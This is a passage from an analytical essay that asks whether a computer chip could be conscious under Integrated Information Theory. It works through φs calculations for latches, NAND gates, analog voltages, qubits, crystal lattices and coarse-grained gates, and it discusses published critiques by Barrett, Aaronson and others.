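| Any group without a complete loop | 0 |

The six-part latch fails, because a smaller loop inside it has more than twice its φs. The smaller loop does qualify, since it contains no loops of its own. There are four such loops, one for each way of choosing a transistor from each inverter, and all have the same φs. (The cap in the revised formula is too high to affect any of these values.)

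The full latch has a lower φs because the two transistors in an inverter largely duplicate each other. Including both mostly dilutes the causes, because it increases the number of possible past states without adding a connection as important as those already in the loop. Half of the transistors would therefore belong to the unit, and the other half would be background. A circuit designer would not divide the latch this way, because it needs all four transistors to be dependable.

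These numbers depend on a crude model. A real wire keeps its charge for a while when neither transistor conducts, so its present state has some effect on its future state, and including this could change the ranking. Still, a loop is clearly not enough to make a latch a unit. Whether the latch qualifies depends on which parts the analyst starts with.

### A gate with two-way electrical influence

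Parts inside a real gate can influence each other in both directions. In a NAND gate, two n-channel transistors sit in series between the output wire and ground, with a short stretch of silicon between them. When the upper transistor conducts and the lower one does not, charge can move either way between the output wire and that stretch, so each affects the other's voltage.

Consider these two conductors alone, each either charged or not, and ignore the rest of the gate. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being charged at the next step, plus a contribution from its own present charge and another from its neighbour's. Over a very short step, each mostly keeps the charge it has. Over a longer step, the charge spreads, and each depends equally on both. If both are charged now and their errors are independent, the formulas give:

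| | Short step | Longer step |
|---|---|---|
| Own charge adds | 88 points | 45 points |
| Neighbour's charge adds | 2 points | 45 points |
| φs of the two together | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| φs of one alone | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Does the pair qualify as a unit? | No | Yes |

The revised formula gives 0.03 against 0.07 for the short time step and 0.15 against 0.07 for the longer one, so the answers stay the same. The idealised gate had a φs of zero at every time step. When charge flows both ways, eligibility depends on how strongly the parts influence each other relative to how strongly each preserves its own state, and this balance varies with the time step.

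Whether two pieces of a NAND gate form a unit could also depend on the gate's inputs, because the test applies to the present state. If the upper transistor stops conducting, the path between the two conductors is broken and the pair's φs falls to zero.

For the whole gate to qualify, influence would have to return to its transistors as well. It can, because a changing voltage on the output wire moves charge on nearby gate electrodes, which slightly alters how well the transistors conduct. But this return path is weak, and the weakest cut determines φs. The gate as a whole could therefore have a small positive φs while two of its conductors have a larger one, and it would then fail like the faintly linked pair in the square.

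Under the original formula this outcome seems likely, because a conductor that reliably holds its charge has a high φs of its own. The outcome is harder to predict under the revised formula, which gives a conductor that is almost certain to keep its charge a φs near zero. The whole gate then has a lower φs to exceed, and a weak return path might be enough. Stray couplings that engineers can safely neglect might therefore determine whether a gate is a unit, just as one percentage point did for α.

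The calculation for the NAND gate also began with conductors that are either charged or uncharged, and the latch calculation began with wires and transistors. None of these are micro units, since each contains many charge carriers and atoms. A proper analysis would have to start from the finest level and first establish that these parts are eligible as units. The number of mappings alone makes this impractical, because even six two-state parts observed over a single step allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ mappings.

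### Gates as micro units in an invented world

Proponents can reply that Findlay and colleagues never claimed to build gates out of transistors in their published calculation. The Boolean units they used are micro units by stipulation, so the units don't need to pass any test.

The reply is sound for the claim about function, since an invented world is enough to support that claim. A designer can also use the calculation to learn which wiring patterns would keep φs low in a real machine if its components behaved as units.

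But the exemption for micro units doesn't apply to silicon, where a gate must qualify as a macro unit. An idealised gate does not qualify, but a real one might, depending on its feedback, its inputs and the time step. If it doesn't, a table with one entry per gate does not describe a candidate system for that chip under IIT, and the φs calculated from the table is not a candidate value for anything in the chip.

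The same limit applies to conclusions that a chip is conscious. Suppose someone designed a chip whose gate diagram had a very high φs. If its gates were not eligible units, that value would not show that the chip was conscious, just as the low values for the 117-unit computer do not show that an ordinary chip lacks consciousness. The chip's finer parts could still form complexes without first combining into gates.

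Even if gates do not qualify as intrinsic units, they may well be "extrinsic units" of a chip. Marshall and colleagues use this term for units at grains where φs is higher than at most finer or coarser grains, but not the highest of all. They expect such grains to match the levels at which scientists find it useful to intervene, such as ion channels and synapses in a brain. If gates are extrinsic units, they are more than a convenient fiction, which would help explain why engineers can predict so much by thinking in terms of them. According to IIT, though, extrinsic units do not exist from the system's own perspective and contribute nothing to its experience.

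## What would the verdict be at the analog or microphysical level?

Nobody knows what φs or Φ a chip would have at a level finer than its gates, because nobody has computed either quantity for a realistic model of any physical system. Barrett, Milinkovic, Mediano and colleagues make this point in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (April 2026), a review that defends IIT on several other matters. All published calculations are for small sets of two-state units that have no parts or memory and update simultaneously. According to Barrett and colleagues, no one has investigated how to carry out IIT's search across grains on a real object.

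The closest thing to a calculation for semiconductor hardware covers at most two electrons and uses a different measure. Tanabe (2020), in *Mutual Information in Coupled Double Quantum Dots*, modelled a pair of quantum dots, specks of semiconductor so small that each can hold at most one electron. Electrons enter and leave the dots from nearby reservoirs, and an electron in one dot repels an electron in the other. Tanabe calculated how often the pair is in each of its four states, with and without the repulsion, and used the difference between the two distributions as a stand-in for integrated information. Stronger repulsion gave a larger difference, which approached 2 bits in one setting. But in that limit one dot is always full and the other always empty, whatever the starting state. Over any interval long enough for the dots to settle, the present state makes no difference to the next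 one, so φs would be zero.

### Voltages instead of bits

Giving equal weight to every possible state, as IIT's calculations do, is easy with bits, but a voltage can take infinitely many values. If it has no upper or lower limit, there is no way to spread a total probability of 1 evenly over all of them. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, raised this against IIT 3.0, the version current at the time. Their example is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, for which nobody can state absolute limits. They make an exception for variables confined to a closed and finite range. (They also objected that IIT 3.0 needed an arbitrary definition of the distance between two states. The current formula has no such distance in it, so that objection has lapsed.)

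The voltage on a chip's wire comes close to meeting the exception, because it normally stays between zero and the supply voltage. An analyst could give equal weight to every value from 0 to 1 V, although a neighbouring wire can briefly push the voltage past these limits when it switches. This even distribution is not unique, because it depends on which quantity the analyst spreads evenly. The energy stored on a wire grows with the square of its voltage, so if every energy is equally likely, the voltage lies in the upper half of its range three times out of four. A finite list of micro states would settle the choice, but nobody has one for a wire.

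Cutting the range into bins restores a finite number of states, but φs then depends on the number of bins. Suppose two wires copy each other's voltage over a range of 1 V, and noise scrambles each voltage within its own 10-millivolt interval. If units could have any number of states, the formulas would give:

| Bins per wire | Width of each bin | φs, original formula | φs, revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
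| 2 | 500 mV | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 mV | 6.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 mV | 13.3 | 0 |
| 200 | 5 mV | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 mV | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether IIT's quantities stay bounded as the states become finer. Without noise, the original φs of these two wires would rise by 2 each time the number of bins doubled, without limit. Noise prevents this here because, once the bins are narrower than the noise, the chance of landing in any particular bin shrinks, and the formula multiplies by that chance. The best bins still differ between the two versions of φs.

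IIT now avoids this problem by allowing each unit only two states, so a wire that counts as one unit has a single threshold. That restriction brings back another of Barrett and Mediano's objections, about memory. IIT's table must list the probability of each next state given the present state alone. A coarse description may not determine these probabilities, because the past can carry information about what comes next that the present coarse state leaves out.

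Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at every step, and a coarse state that is 1 when the number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The chance that the coarse state stays at 1 depends on how far the number is above the threshold, which the coarse state doesn't record. The number can rise or fall without limit, so there is no uniform distribution over its possible values to average over.

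A wire's voltage has limits, so consider a bounded version. Divide the range from 0 to 1 V into ten levels, and let the voltage move up or down one level at each step with equal probability. (At the top and bottom levels it stays put instead of leaving the range.) The five upper levels count as 1. Only the lowest of these five borders on the 0 range, so only from there can the wire change to 0 in one step. If the wire is 1 now, the chance that it will still be 1 depends on what the analyst assumes about its past:

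| Assumption about the wire | Chance of staying 1 | φs of the wire alone, original | φs, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was 0 one step ago | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All five upper levels are equally likely | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| It was 1 one step ago | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

A table with one row for "1" can hold only one of these answers. Under Marshall and colleagues' rule for coarse units, the analyst sets the unit to 1 by using every compatible fine state equally often, which gives the middle answer. This is a reasonable reply to Barrett and Mediano where a finite fine-grained table exists, but it doesn't help with their unbounded example. They also found that weighting entire past histories equally doesn't always give a stable answer. Even for the bounded wire, 0.90 is the figure for a wire whose recent past is unknown, and every real wire has a particular recent past.

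Barrett and Mediano argue that Φ is undefined if even one way of dividing the system has memory, meaning that its next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one, because the theory requires a maximum over all divisions. A chip has many such divisions. At intervals shorter than the clock period, a wire that reads 1 may be rising, falling or steady, so the bit alone doesn't determine what happens next. Thompson's evolved circuit behaved differently on two occasions when all its bits were the same. Registers read once per clock period are an exception, because designers make the period long enough for everything else to settle. Clocked bits therefore meet the requirements of IIT's formulas unusually well, but this isn't evidence that φs is highest for them.

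If these problems were solved, analysis at the analog level would probably change the published finding that φs is exactly zero for the 117-unit computer as a whole. Such zeros come from one-way influence, which is rare in a physical circuit. When registers switch, they draw current, which lowers the shared supply voltage and slightly alters the clock's timing. In the first section's one-way pair, where B copies A and A is 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, φs is zero. If B instead influences A slightly, so that A matches B 51 per cent of the time, φs rises to 0.013. Because neither unit has any φs alone, the pair is then a complex at that grain.

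A whole chip might still not be a complex, because it contains many tight loops whose φs would easily exceed 0.013. Weak analog coupling is more likely to raise the computer's φs from zero to a very small number than to merge its small complexes into a large one. The exceptions would be places where the parts have almost no φs of their own. The revised formula makes these more common because it gives very reliable parts a φs near zero.

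### Electrons and quantum states

IIT's requirement of independent units is a problem at the level of the electrons that produce the voltages, because conservation of charge makes the next states of sites that share an electron depend on each other. If two neighbouring sites in a crystal share one electron, and it has an even chance of hopping to the other site, the next state will always have exactly one occupied site. But multiplying the two sites' separate probabilities, as IIT's formulas do, gives a 25 per cent chance that the electron has vanished and a 25 per cent chance that there are two of them.

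Quantum mechanics adds entanglement, in which a group of particles has a definite joint state but the individual particles do not have definite states of their own. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, extended part of IIT to cover it. They replace the table of probabilities with the equations of quantum mechanics, use qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) as units, and treat entangled units as indivisible when calculating effects. They compute the integrated information of a single mechanism, or group of units, which corresponds to the value of one distinction. They leave φs and Φ for later work, and the code they released handles two or three qubits.

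Their main example is the controlled-NOT gate, which leaves its first input alone and flips the second if the first is 1. With ordinary inputs of 1 and 0, the quantum calculation gives the same answer as the classical one: the first input alone has an effect worth 1 ibit, and the two inputs together have another effect worth 1 ibit. With a different input, the gate produces an entangled pair of qubits, which have a value of 2 ibits together and none individually.

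A study of three qubits compared two kinds of entanglement. In the GHZ state, all three qubits are 0 or all three are 1, and only the trio has any integrated information. In the W state, exactly one qubit is 1, with equal chances for each, and each qubit and each pair has integrated information as well. If "1" means that a site is occupied, the W state resembles one electron shared equally among three sites. Electrons in a crystal can spread over far more sites, so the groups that the analysis has to treat as indivisible might be very large.

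Even a tiny piece of semiconductor is far more complex than a system of three qubits. A cube of silicon ten nanometres across, about the size of a small transistor's channel, contains roughly 50,000 atoms. The standard description of n qubits needs 4ⁿ numbers, which is 64 for three qubits and about 10³⁰ for fifty.

Size is one obstacle, and another is that the method applies only to reversible processes, in which the present state determines the past one. A chip's logic is irreversible. For example, an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three input combinations. Engineers can build an AND function from reversible quantum gates, but they need extra qubits to hold the information that an ordinary AND gate discards. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham say that the analysis must include these extra qubits, because leaving them out would introduce an observer's point of view. They also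 doubt whether a qubit remains the same unit from one update to the next, as the parts of a complex must.

The grain at which a chip has its highest φs could depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. After a quantum measurement, infinitely many earlier states could have led to the result, and Albantakis, Prentner and Durham know of no method for assigning them probabilities. If measurements are real, spontaneous collapses, they think the resulting state would specify almost no cause. Quantum systems would then be poor substrates of consciousness, and coarser levels could more easily have a higher φs. If hidden variables determine the outcome instead, the quantum level might specify much more about its causes.

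### Fields

Physicists describe particles as ripples in fields, which have a value at every point in space. *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (Barrett, 2014) therefore proposes that consciousness belongs to the fundamental fields. In practice this means the electromagnetic field, because the strong and weak nuclear forces barely reach beyond an atom's nucleus and gravity only attracts, so none of them produces the right kind of complex structure. Barrett thinks of neurons as scaffolding that holds a complicated electromagnetic field in place.

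One of Barrett's examples is a photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off. An earlier version of IIT assigned it 1 bit of information because it has two states. But electrons inside its wire fluctuate among many states, and the field around it could have had countless other shapes, so a calculation over the field would give a figure other than 1 bit. Barrett concludes that a discrete model chosen by an observer cannot substitute for the field.

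A chip's electromagnetic field extends beyond its gates, through the insulation between wires, and varies with the wires' spacing, so two chips with the same gate diagram but different layouts would have different fields. Software would matter only through the voltages it causes. A computer simulating a brain would have a field much like that of the same computer running a spreadsheet, and very unlike a brain's. Barrett's proposal matches the view of IIT's proponents on this point.

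Barrett's proposal gives no verdict on the chip because no formula yet exists for the integrated information of a field. Barrett writes that such a formula should apply to continuous space and time and should not depend on the observer's units, orientation or choice of origin. Until someone finds one, Barrett argues, we must remain agnostic about the integrated information of photodiodes, "or of anything". A running processor has an intricate field, but designers also work hard to keep the signals on its wires from disturbing each other, and either fact might turn out to matter more.

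The change might also require IIT to give up one of its central ideas. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the only way to avoid the problem of memory may be to calculate everything from the system's instantaneous state. As the theory stands, a transistor that is off but could turn on differs from one that is stuck off. If both produced the same field at a given moment, a formula of the new kind would give the same result for both. Barrett and colleagues reply that causal mechanisms would still matter, because complicated states require complicated mechanisms to produce them. On that view, mechanisms are a cause of consciousness, whereas IIT identifies consciousness with causal power.

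### Grids of simple units

Finer levels might reverse the verdict rather than leave it open. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT attributes vast amounts of consciousness to trivial circuits. He relied on expander graphs, networks in which every group of elements has many connections to the rest, so any division of the network severs many connections. According to IIT, a large enough circuit of this type would be far more conscious than a person, even if all it did was correct errors in stored data.

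Tononi accepted the conclusion. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi called the expander wiring unnecessary, because a flat square grid of exclusive-OR gates would also be conscious. Someone who looks at a blank wall is aware of many locations and how they lie relative to each other. Tononi argued that a grid has the causal relations needed to create such a space from its own perspective, whether its elements are on or off. Aaronson answered that this confuses seeing a wall with being one, and asked why a rope shouldn't qualify too. By the measure then in use, a grid of n gates had a Φ of about √n, since a cut across the middle of a million-gate grid severs about a thousand connections. A line of gates had a small Φ that did not grow with its length.

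Under the 2023 formula for φs, a closed loop of gates does qualify. Mayeux's *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (October 2026) considers a ring of N binary units. Each unit takes input from itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, and becomes 1 at the next step if an odd number of those three inputs are 1. Changing any one input always changes the unit's output, so a unit that loses an input to a cut is equally likely to become 0 or 1. The loss across a cut is therefore the number of units that lose an input.

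Mayeux proved that if a ring has eight or more units and the number of units is not a multiple of three, the whole ring has a φs of at least 4 and every smaller group of its units has less than 4. The ring is therefore a complex among all sets of its own units, though the proof does not cover coarser grains. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step.

Mayeux's inequalities imply that the ring's φs stays below 8 however large the ring is, which fits Aaronson's small constant for a line. Φ, however, grows rapidly with the ring's size. Every run of three or more neighbouring units forms a distinction, and every collection of distinctions that overlap in the right way adds a relation. The number of possible collections doubles with each distinction added. For a ring whose units are all 1, Mayeux proved that Φ is at least 26 million with 20 units and at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶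 with 40. By comparison, the complexes in the 117-unit computer had a Φ of at most 6.

### The silicon crystal

A chip is mostly a single crystal of silicon, a lattice in which each atom is bonded to four neighbours and influences their motion as they influence its own. If this lattice formed one large complex, the exclusion postulate would prevent the transistors and gates inside it from belonging to any other. The chip would then be conscious, and by the same argument a quartz pebble could be too. The chip's experience would have almost nothing to do with its program and would continue with the power off.

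The results for grids don't establish the verdict at the microphysical level, because they concern indivisible binary units that follow a particular rule. An atom has a position, a velocity and many electrons, and nobody knows what binary units would make it up. The rule that units follow also matters as much as how they are connected. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2014) considers a square lattice of 2,500 tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Its measure of integration, the information that one half of the lattice carries about the other, can grow with the length of the cut between the halves. Near absolute zero, though, all the magnets line up and the measure drops to 1 bit. This measure is not IIT's φs or Φ, but it shows that the same lattice can be strongly or weakly integrated depending on its temperature.

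Noise is a further obstacle to large complexes. The original φs multiplies the loss from a cut by the probability that every unit in the set reaches the specified state. If each unit in Mayeux's ring erred one time in a hundred, that probability would be 0.82 for 20 units but 0.00004 for 1,000, and the larger ring's φs would be below 0.0004. A set of units that each err with probability e cannot keep a substantial φs once it contains many more than 1/e units, because the probability that they all reach the specified state falls exponentially with size, while the number of local connections grows only in proportion to it. Noise reduces φs much less in small groups, so a noisy lattice favours small complexes.

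Heat in a crystal arguably isn't noise, because the motion of the atoms is part of the crystal's own state. With every atom and electron included, the crystal might be close to deterministic, which could allow very large complexes under the original formula. But the revised formula caps φs at zero when the next state is certain, so a perfectly deterministic crystal would have no complexes at that grain, and neither would Mayeux's ring. If each unit of a lattice instead has a very low error rate e, the cap rises with the lattice's size because the errors add up. The revised formula could then favour complexes of up to roughly 1/e units, which is a billion units if e is one in a billion.

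A possible reversal is therefore most serious for the formula proponents used to find that the 117-unit computer was fragmented. They could not consistently rely on that result while using the later cap to dismiss the crystal. The cap also removes the contrast between the computer and its target at that grain.

### Sand and dust

Tononi and Koch say that a grain of sand has no experience because it has hardly any states distinguishable from within. They offer the example "for the sake of the argument", without a calculation. Most sand is quartz, and a grain half a millimetre across contains about 10¹⁹ atoms, so it has plenty of states at the atomic level. Their claim would have to be that those states make no irreducible difference to the grain as a whole. They add that heaping up things with zero Φ cannot produce a positive Φ. That is plausible for a sand dune, whose grains barely affect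 one another. But the atoms inside a grain are bound together, and units with little or no φs of their own can form a complex if they interact.

Barrett and colleagues instead take the theory to imply that substrates of consciousness fill all of space and time without gaps, and that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one. Following Tononi, they use the term "ontological dust" for nearly all of these substrates, which would be minute and have almost no content. On this reading, a grain of sand consists of many tiny substrates but isn't conscious as a whole. The absence of gaps is an additional assumption, since a unit that belongs to no set with a positive φs belongs to no complex. This assumption is more plausible for atoms, which always act on each other in both directions, than for idealised gates.

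Barrett and colleagues also try to make large conscious grids less troubling. They argue that an inactive grid would experience an empty, unchanging space, which they regard as minimal consciousness even if Φ is huge. This description fits a silicon crystal less well, because its atoms vibrate trillions of times a second. If the crystal were a complex, its state would change constantly, though its uniform structure might still give it little more than a sense of extension.

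At least at room temperature, and for units that are noisy on their own scale, a chip seems more likely to divide into many tiny complexes than to form a single complex spanning the whole crystal. Tononi and Koch also suspected that a chip would divide this way, but they pointed to the few connections of each logic gate. Here the limit would come from noise among atoms and electrons, and it would apply equally to a blank piece of silicon with no circuit on it.

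## Can proponents justify giving the gate level priority?

If a chip's gate-level description had a higher φs than any finer-grained one, proponents could set aside the physics of atoms and fields. This is possible in principle, because a coarse description can have more causal power than a fine one when the fine one is noisy or redundant, and engineers design digital circuits to suppress noise.

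### Four states become two

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi demonstrated the effect in a 2013 paper, which Hoel (2016) reprinted in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*. They measured effective information, not φs. Effective information is how much an experimenter learns, on average, about a system's next state by setting its present state, when every present state gets equal weight.

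A survey, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024), has an example small enough to work by hand. Three of the system's four states scramble among themselves, and the fourth persists:

| Present state | Next 1 | Next 2 | Next 3 | Next 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

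Setting the system to state 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of each of three next states from 1/4 to 1/3, which contributes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Setting it to state 4 raises the probability of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The effective information is the mean over the four settings, (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one coarse state leaves two coarse states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting either one therefore raises its probability from 1/2 to 1, which is worth 1 bit, so the coarse description has more effective information than the fine one. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) extends the example to any number of scrambling states. The coarse value is always 1 bit, but the fine value drops to about 0.54 bits with seven scrambling states and one that persists, and to 0.01 bits with 999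 scrambling states.

The coarse description has the higher value because it changes the weights. State 4 counts for a quarter of the settings at the fine level and half at the coarse level. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the coarse probabilities should be sums of the fine ones. The merged state would then have a weight of 3/4 and state 4 a weight of 1/4, so the coarse value would be 3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits, and the coarse description would lose its advantage.

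Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi defend the change of weights by arguing that a fair test at any level gives equal weight to the alternatives at that level. Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code, which lets a sender get more through a noisy line by choosing signals that the receiver can tell apart. The comparison works well for a person who wants to control a system or communicate through it, but it is less convincing for IIT, which concerns a system's power over itself, because nobody inside the system chooses the signals.

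The effect does not depend on one particular measure. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) found cases of it with every measure of causation it tested, and the gain was larger when the fine level was noisier and more redundant. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016) extended the question from effective information to integrated information, though it used an older version of IIT.

The four-state system cannot serve as an example for φs, because it would have to consist of two binary units whose next states would not be independent. Three of their four combined states lead to one another and to themselves with equal probability, and never to the fourth. But Marshall and colleagues give examples that use the 2023 formula. Besides the unit α, made from two noisy AND-like units, they describe a network of four units with a φs of 0.020. The pairs with the highest φs in that network reach 0.044. Treating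 each of those pairs as one coarse unit gives a two-unit system with a φs of 1.004.

Aaronson's objection is weaker here. Marshall and colleagues also give coarse states equal weight, but recalculating α's φs with Aaronson's weights lowers it only from 0.788 to about 0.36, which is still far above the 0.005 for the pair inside α. Much of the gain in φs comes from removing uncertainty about causes and from comparing a single unit with chance instead of with a cut version of itself.

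### From noisy parts to a reliable bit

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi suggest that engineered systems that compensate for noise may also work at a coarse level. Their examples with logic gates, however, treat the gates as the fine level. In one, grouping four noisy AND gates into two pairs raises effective information from 1.15 bits to 1.55. In another, grouping six noiseless but redundant AND gates into three pairs raises it from 2.43 bits to 3. The principle that might favor gates over transistors might therefore also favor larger blocks over gates.

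A simple model shows what noise suppression does below the level of a bit. Engineers sometimes protect an important bit by keeping three copies that vote. Suppose that at every step each copy takes on the majority value of all three, but errs one time in ten. The coarse description is a single bit, equal to the majority, and it errs only 2.8 per cent of the time. Applying the formulas gives:

| Measure | Three copies | One voted bit |
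|---|---|---|
| Effective information | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| φs, original formula | 0 | 0.93 |
| φs, revised formula | 0 | 0.04 |

The coarse description has slightly less effective information than the fine one. Four of the eight fine states have a majority of 1 and four have a majority of 0, so merging them leaves the weights unchanged and can only discard information. The same holds for any wire whose ranges for 0 and 1 are equally wide, so effective information gives no reason to prefer bits to voltages there.

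The voted bit is far better by φs. But the three copies have a φs of exactly zero in every state, because noise suppression has made each one dispensable. At least two copies always agree, so cutting the outputs of the third changes nothing. Under IIT's rules, parts with a φs of zero cannot form a unit, so the voted bit does not qualify.

A wire on a chip differs from this model because each of its many electrons slightly affects the voltage. That might give the electrons a φs just above zero and make the wire eligible. Proponents' case for including the wire would then depend on influences that engineers work to make irrelevant.

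### Gates as black boxes

The voting example merges similar parts, but a gate's parts are dissimilar. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* says that averaging may blur causal power in "biological and electronic systems", whose parts have specialized functions. It proposes treating a group of parts as a black box instead. The analyst takes the box's state from its output at a certain moment and ignores the states of the parts inside. To set the box to 0 or 1, the analyst sets only its output.

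Black-boxing can raise Φ without removing any noise. The paper illustrates this with a simplified neuron that has three synapses, a cell body and the part of the axon where spikes begin. Each synapse receives one signal, so no part responds directly to two incoming signals, but the neuron as a whole receives all three. Coarse units can therefore share more inputs and outputs than their parts do, and subsets of them can have joint causes and effects that no subset of the parts has. NAND gates fit this pattern well because each transistor responds to one input, while the gate responds to both.

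The paper set four conditions for a black box. It must have an input, an output and at least two states that an observer can read from the output. Its internal parts must be hidden, they must contribute causally to the output, and they must not belong to another box. An idealised NAND gate meets all four, but it fails the newer requirement that the parts together have a φs above zero, because influence runs through it in only one direction. The published method that best suits gates therefore relies on rules and a version of Φ that proponents have since replaced.

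Even under the older rules, black-boxing did not always single out one level. The paper applied it to a model of the fission yeast cell cycle and found several levels with higher Φ than their neighbours. A gate could be such a local peak without having the highest Φ in the chip.

### Gates that almost never err

All these arguments count reliability in favour of the coarse level. The cap of −log₂ p that Mayner and colleagues placed on φs works the other way. For a single unit that copies its own state, the two formulas give:

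| Chance of error per step | φs, original formula | φs, revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The revised value peaks at 0.427, when the unit keeps its state 74.4 per cent of the time. Larger systems show a similar balance. When Mayner and colleagues varied the noise in a six-unit network, φs was highest at an intermediate level. With much more noise, the network broke up into pairs.

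Which of two grains has the higher φs can also change. It did for α, which now has a lower φs than its constituents unless they are noisy enough. The cap would reduce the φs of the four-state system's coarse version to zero, because each of its two states always leads to itself.

Gates in a working chip err far less often than any of these units. A chip with a billion gates might take a billion steps a second and make one error a year. The chance that any gate errs at a given step would then be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so φs for all the gates together would be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no smaller set of gates could exceed that. This low cap weakens the gate level's claim to priority, even though it seems to strongly support a negative verdict. Two finer parts that copied each other with an error rate of 10 per cent would have a φs of 0.30, which is higher than that of any set of gates in the chip.

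Proponents might answer that an engineer's error rate is the wrong one. IIT averages over all the fine states compatible with a 1, including voltages near the cutoff between 0 and 1, which a working gate seldom has when the clock ticks. Mayner and colleagues list this uncertainty about the fine state as one source of unpredictability at coarse grains, along with noise in the parts and fluctuations in the background.

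If these sources raise the error rate to one in a thousand, the cap for a loop of two gates is still very low, at 0.003. For a thousand gates it is 1.4, because the chances of error add up. The revision therefore restricts small groups of gates the most, and the complexes in the 117-unit computer were of this kind. The cap does not force larger groups to have a low φs, but their wiring may still give them one.

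### A low value at one grain is not a ceiling

A complex must have a higher φs than its rivals at every grain, so calculating φs at one grain gives a lower bound on the highest value but no upper bound. Marshall and colleagues had not tried every way of forming coarse units in their four-unit network, so they conclude only that the best grain does "at least as well as" 1.004.

The same reasoning applies to low results. If every large set of gates has a φs near zero, no large set of gates is a complex, but a large set of finer parts could still be one. To rule that out, proponents need to establish an upper bound on the φs of any large system at a finer grain.

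A gate-level calculation can contribute to such an argument by setting a threshold for overlapping systems. Suppose a memory loop made of two gates is an eligible system with a φs of 1.37. Any system that overlaps the loop, at whatever grain, must then have a φs above 1.37 to be a complex. If the chip has loops like this everywhere, proponents need only show that larger systems have a φs below 1.37, which is easier than showing that they have almost none.

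This strategy requires the gates, or the loops they form, to qualify as units. It also depends on the original formula, because the revised one would lower the value a larger system has to exceed from 1.37 to almost zero when the gates are reliable. An upper bound on φs does not by itself limit the amount of experience, since Φ can be enormous in a system whose φs is modest. Proponents therefore have to either show that large systems are not complexes or bound Φ separately.

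### Few wires as an upper bound

Tononi and Koch's argument from small fan-in and fan-out is the obvious candidate for an upper bound. They did not work it out, but one can do so using the formula for φs.

Suppose we divide any system of binary units into two equal halves, with w connections running from the first half to the second. Cutting these connections replaces each severed input with a random bit, which matches the input's actual value half the time. Severing a connection can therefore at most halve the probability that the unit it feeds reaches the specified state, so each severed connection loses at most 1 ibit and the whole cut loses at most w ibits.

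The φs of the system can be somewhat higher than the cost of this cut, because the analyst divides each loss by the number of possible connections before picking the minimum. For n units, a one-way cut between equal halves severs n²/4 possible connections, and no cut severs as many as n². The cut that determines φs can therefore cost at most four times as much as the one between the halves. This gives

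φs < 4w.

If ten wires lead from one half of a circuit to the other, φs is below 40, even if a million wires lead back. If no wires lead across in one direction, φs is zero, as in every feed-forward system.

The bound holds, but it can be large even when each unit has few connections. A large processor might have millions of wires crossing between its halves although each gate has only two or three inputs. Mayeux's rings are an even clearer counterexample, because each unit has only three inputs. The bound holds for them too, since only two units in one half lose an input, but the whole ring is still a complex among the sets of its own units under the original formula.

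A bottleneck or a one-way path, together with smaller systems that have a higher φs, keeps large complexes from forming. The 117-unit computer has these features, and low fan-in alone would not have been enough. Tononi and Koch's conclusion could therefore be right for ordinary processors even though their reason is insufficient.

The derivation also assumes that units influence one another only through the connections counted in w. In a real chip, gates also interact through the shared power supply and through coupling between neighbouring wires. A few weak links don't raise φs much, because φs is measured across the minimum partition and cutting those links has little effect. But the effect of a cut is summed over all the units that lose an input, so a great many weak links can matter.

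Suppose that interference from one half of a chip lowers each gate's chance of a correct output in the other half by one in a billion. Cutting that influence loses about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ ibits per gate, or 0.7 ibits across half a billion gates. However, such a chip would be unusable, because it would make an error about once every two steps. If the chip makes only one error a year, the total loss is below 10⁻¹⁶ ibits, provided that it is equally reliable when its registers hold random bits, as IIT's calculation requires. Noise margins therefore protect the sparse-connection argument well at the gate level, because cutting interference that never changes a bit adds nothing to the loss.

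The protection disappears at finer grains. A finer unit could be defined as 1 when a wire's voltage is above its usual resting value and 0 when it is below. Random noise of about 10 millivolts makes the two states equally likely. Suppose a neighbouring wire pushes the voltage up or down by another 10 millivolts, depending on the neighbouring wire's state. This disturbance is negligible for a gate with a noise margin of half a volt, but an upward push raises the finer unit's chance of being 1 from 50 to 84 per cent, and cutting the link between the wires removes about 0.6 ibits.

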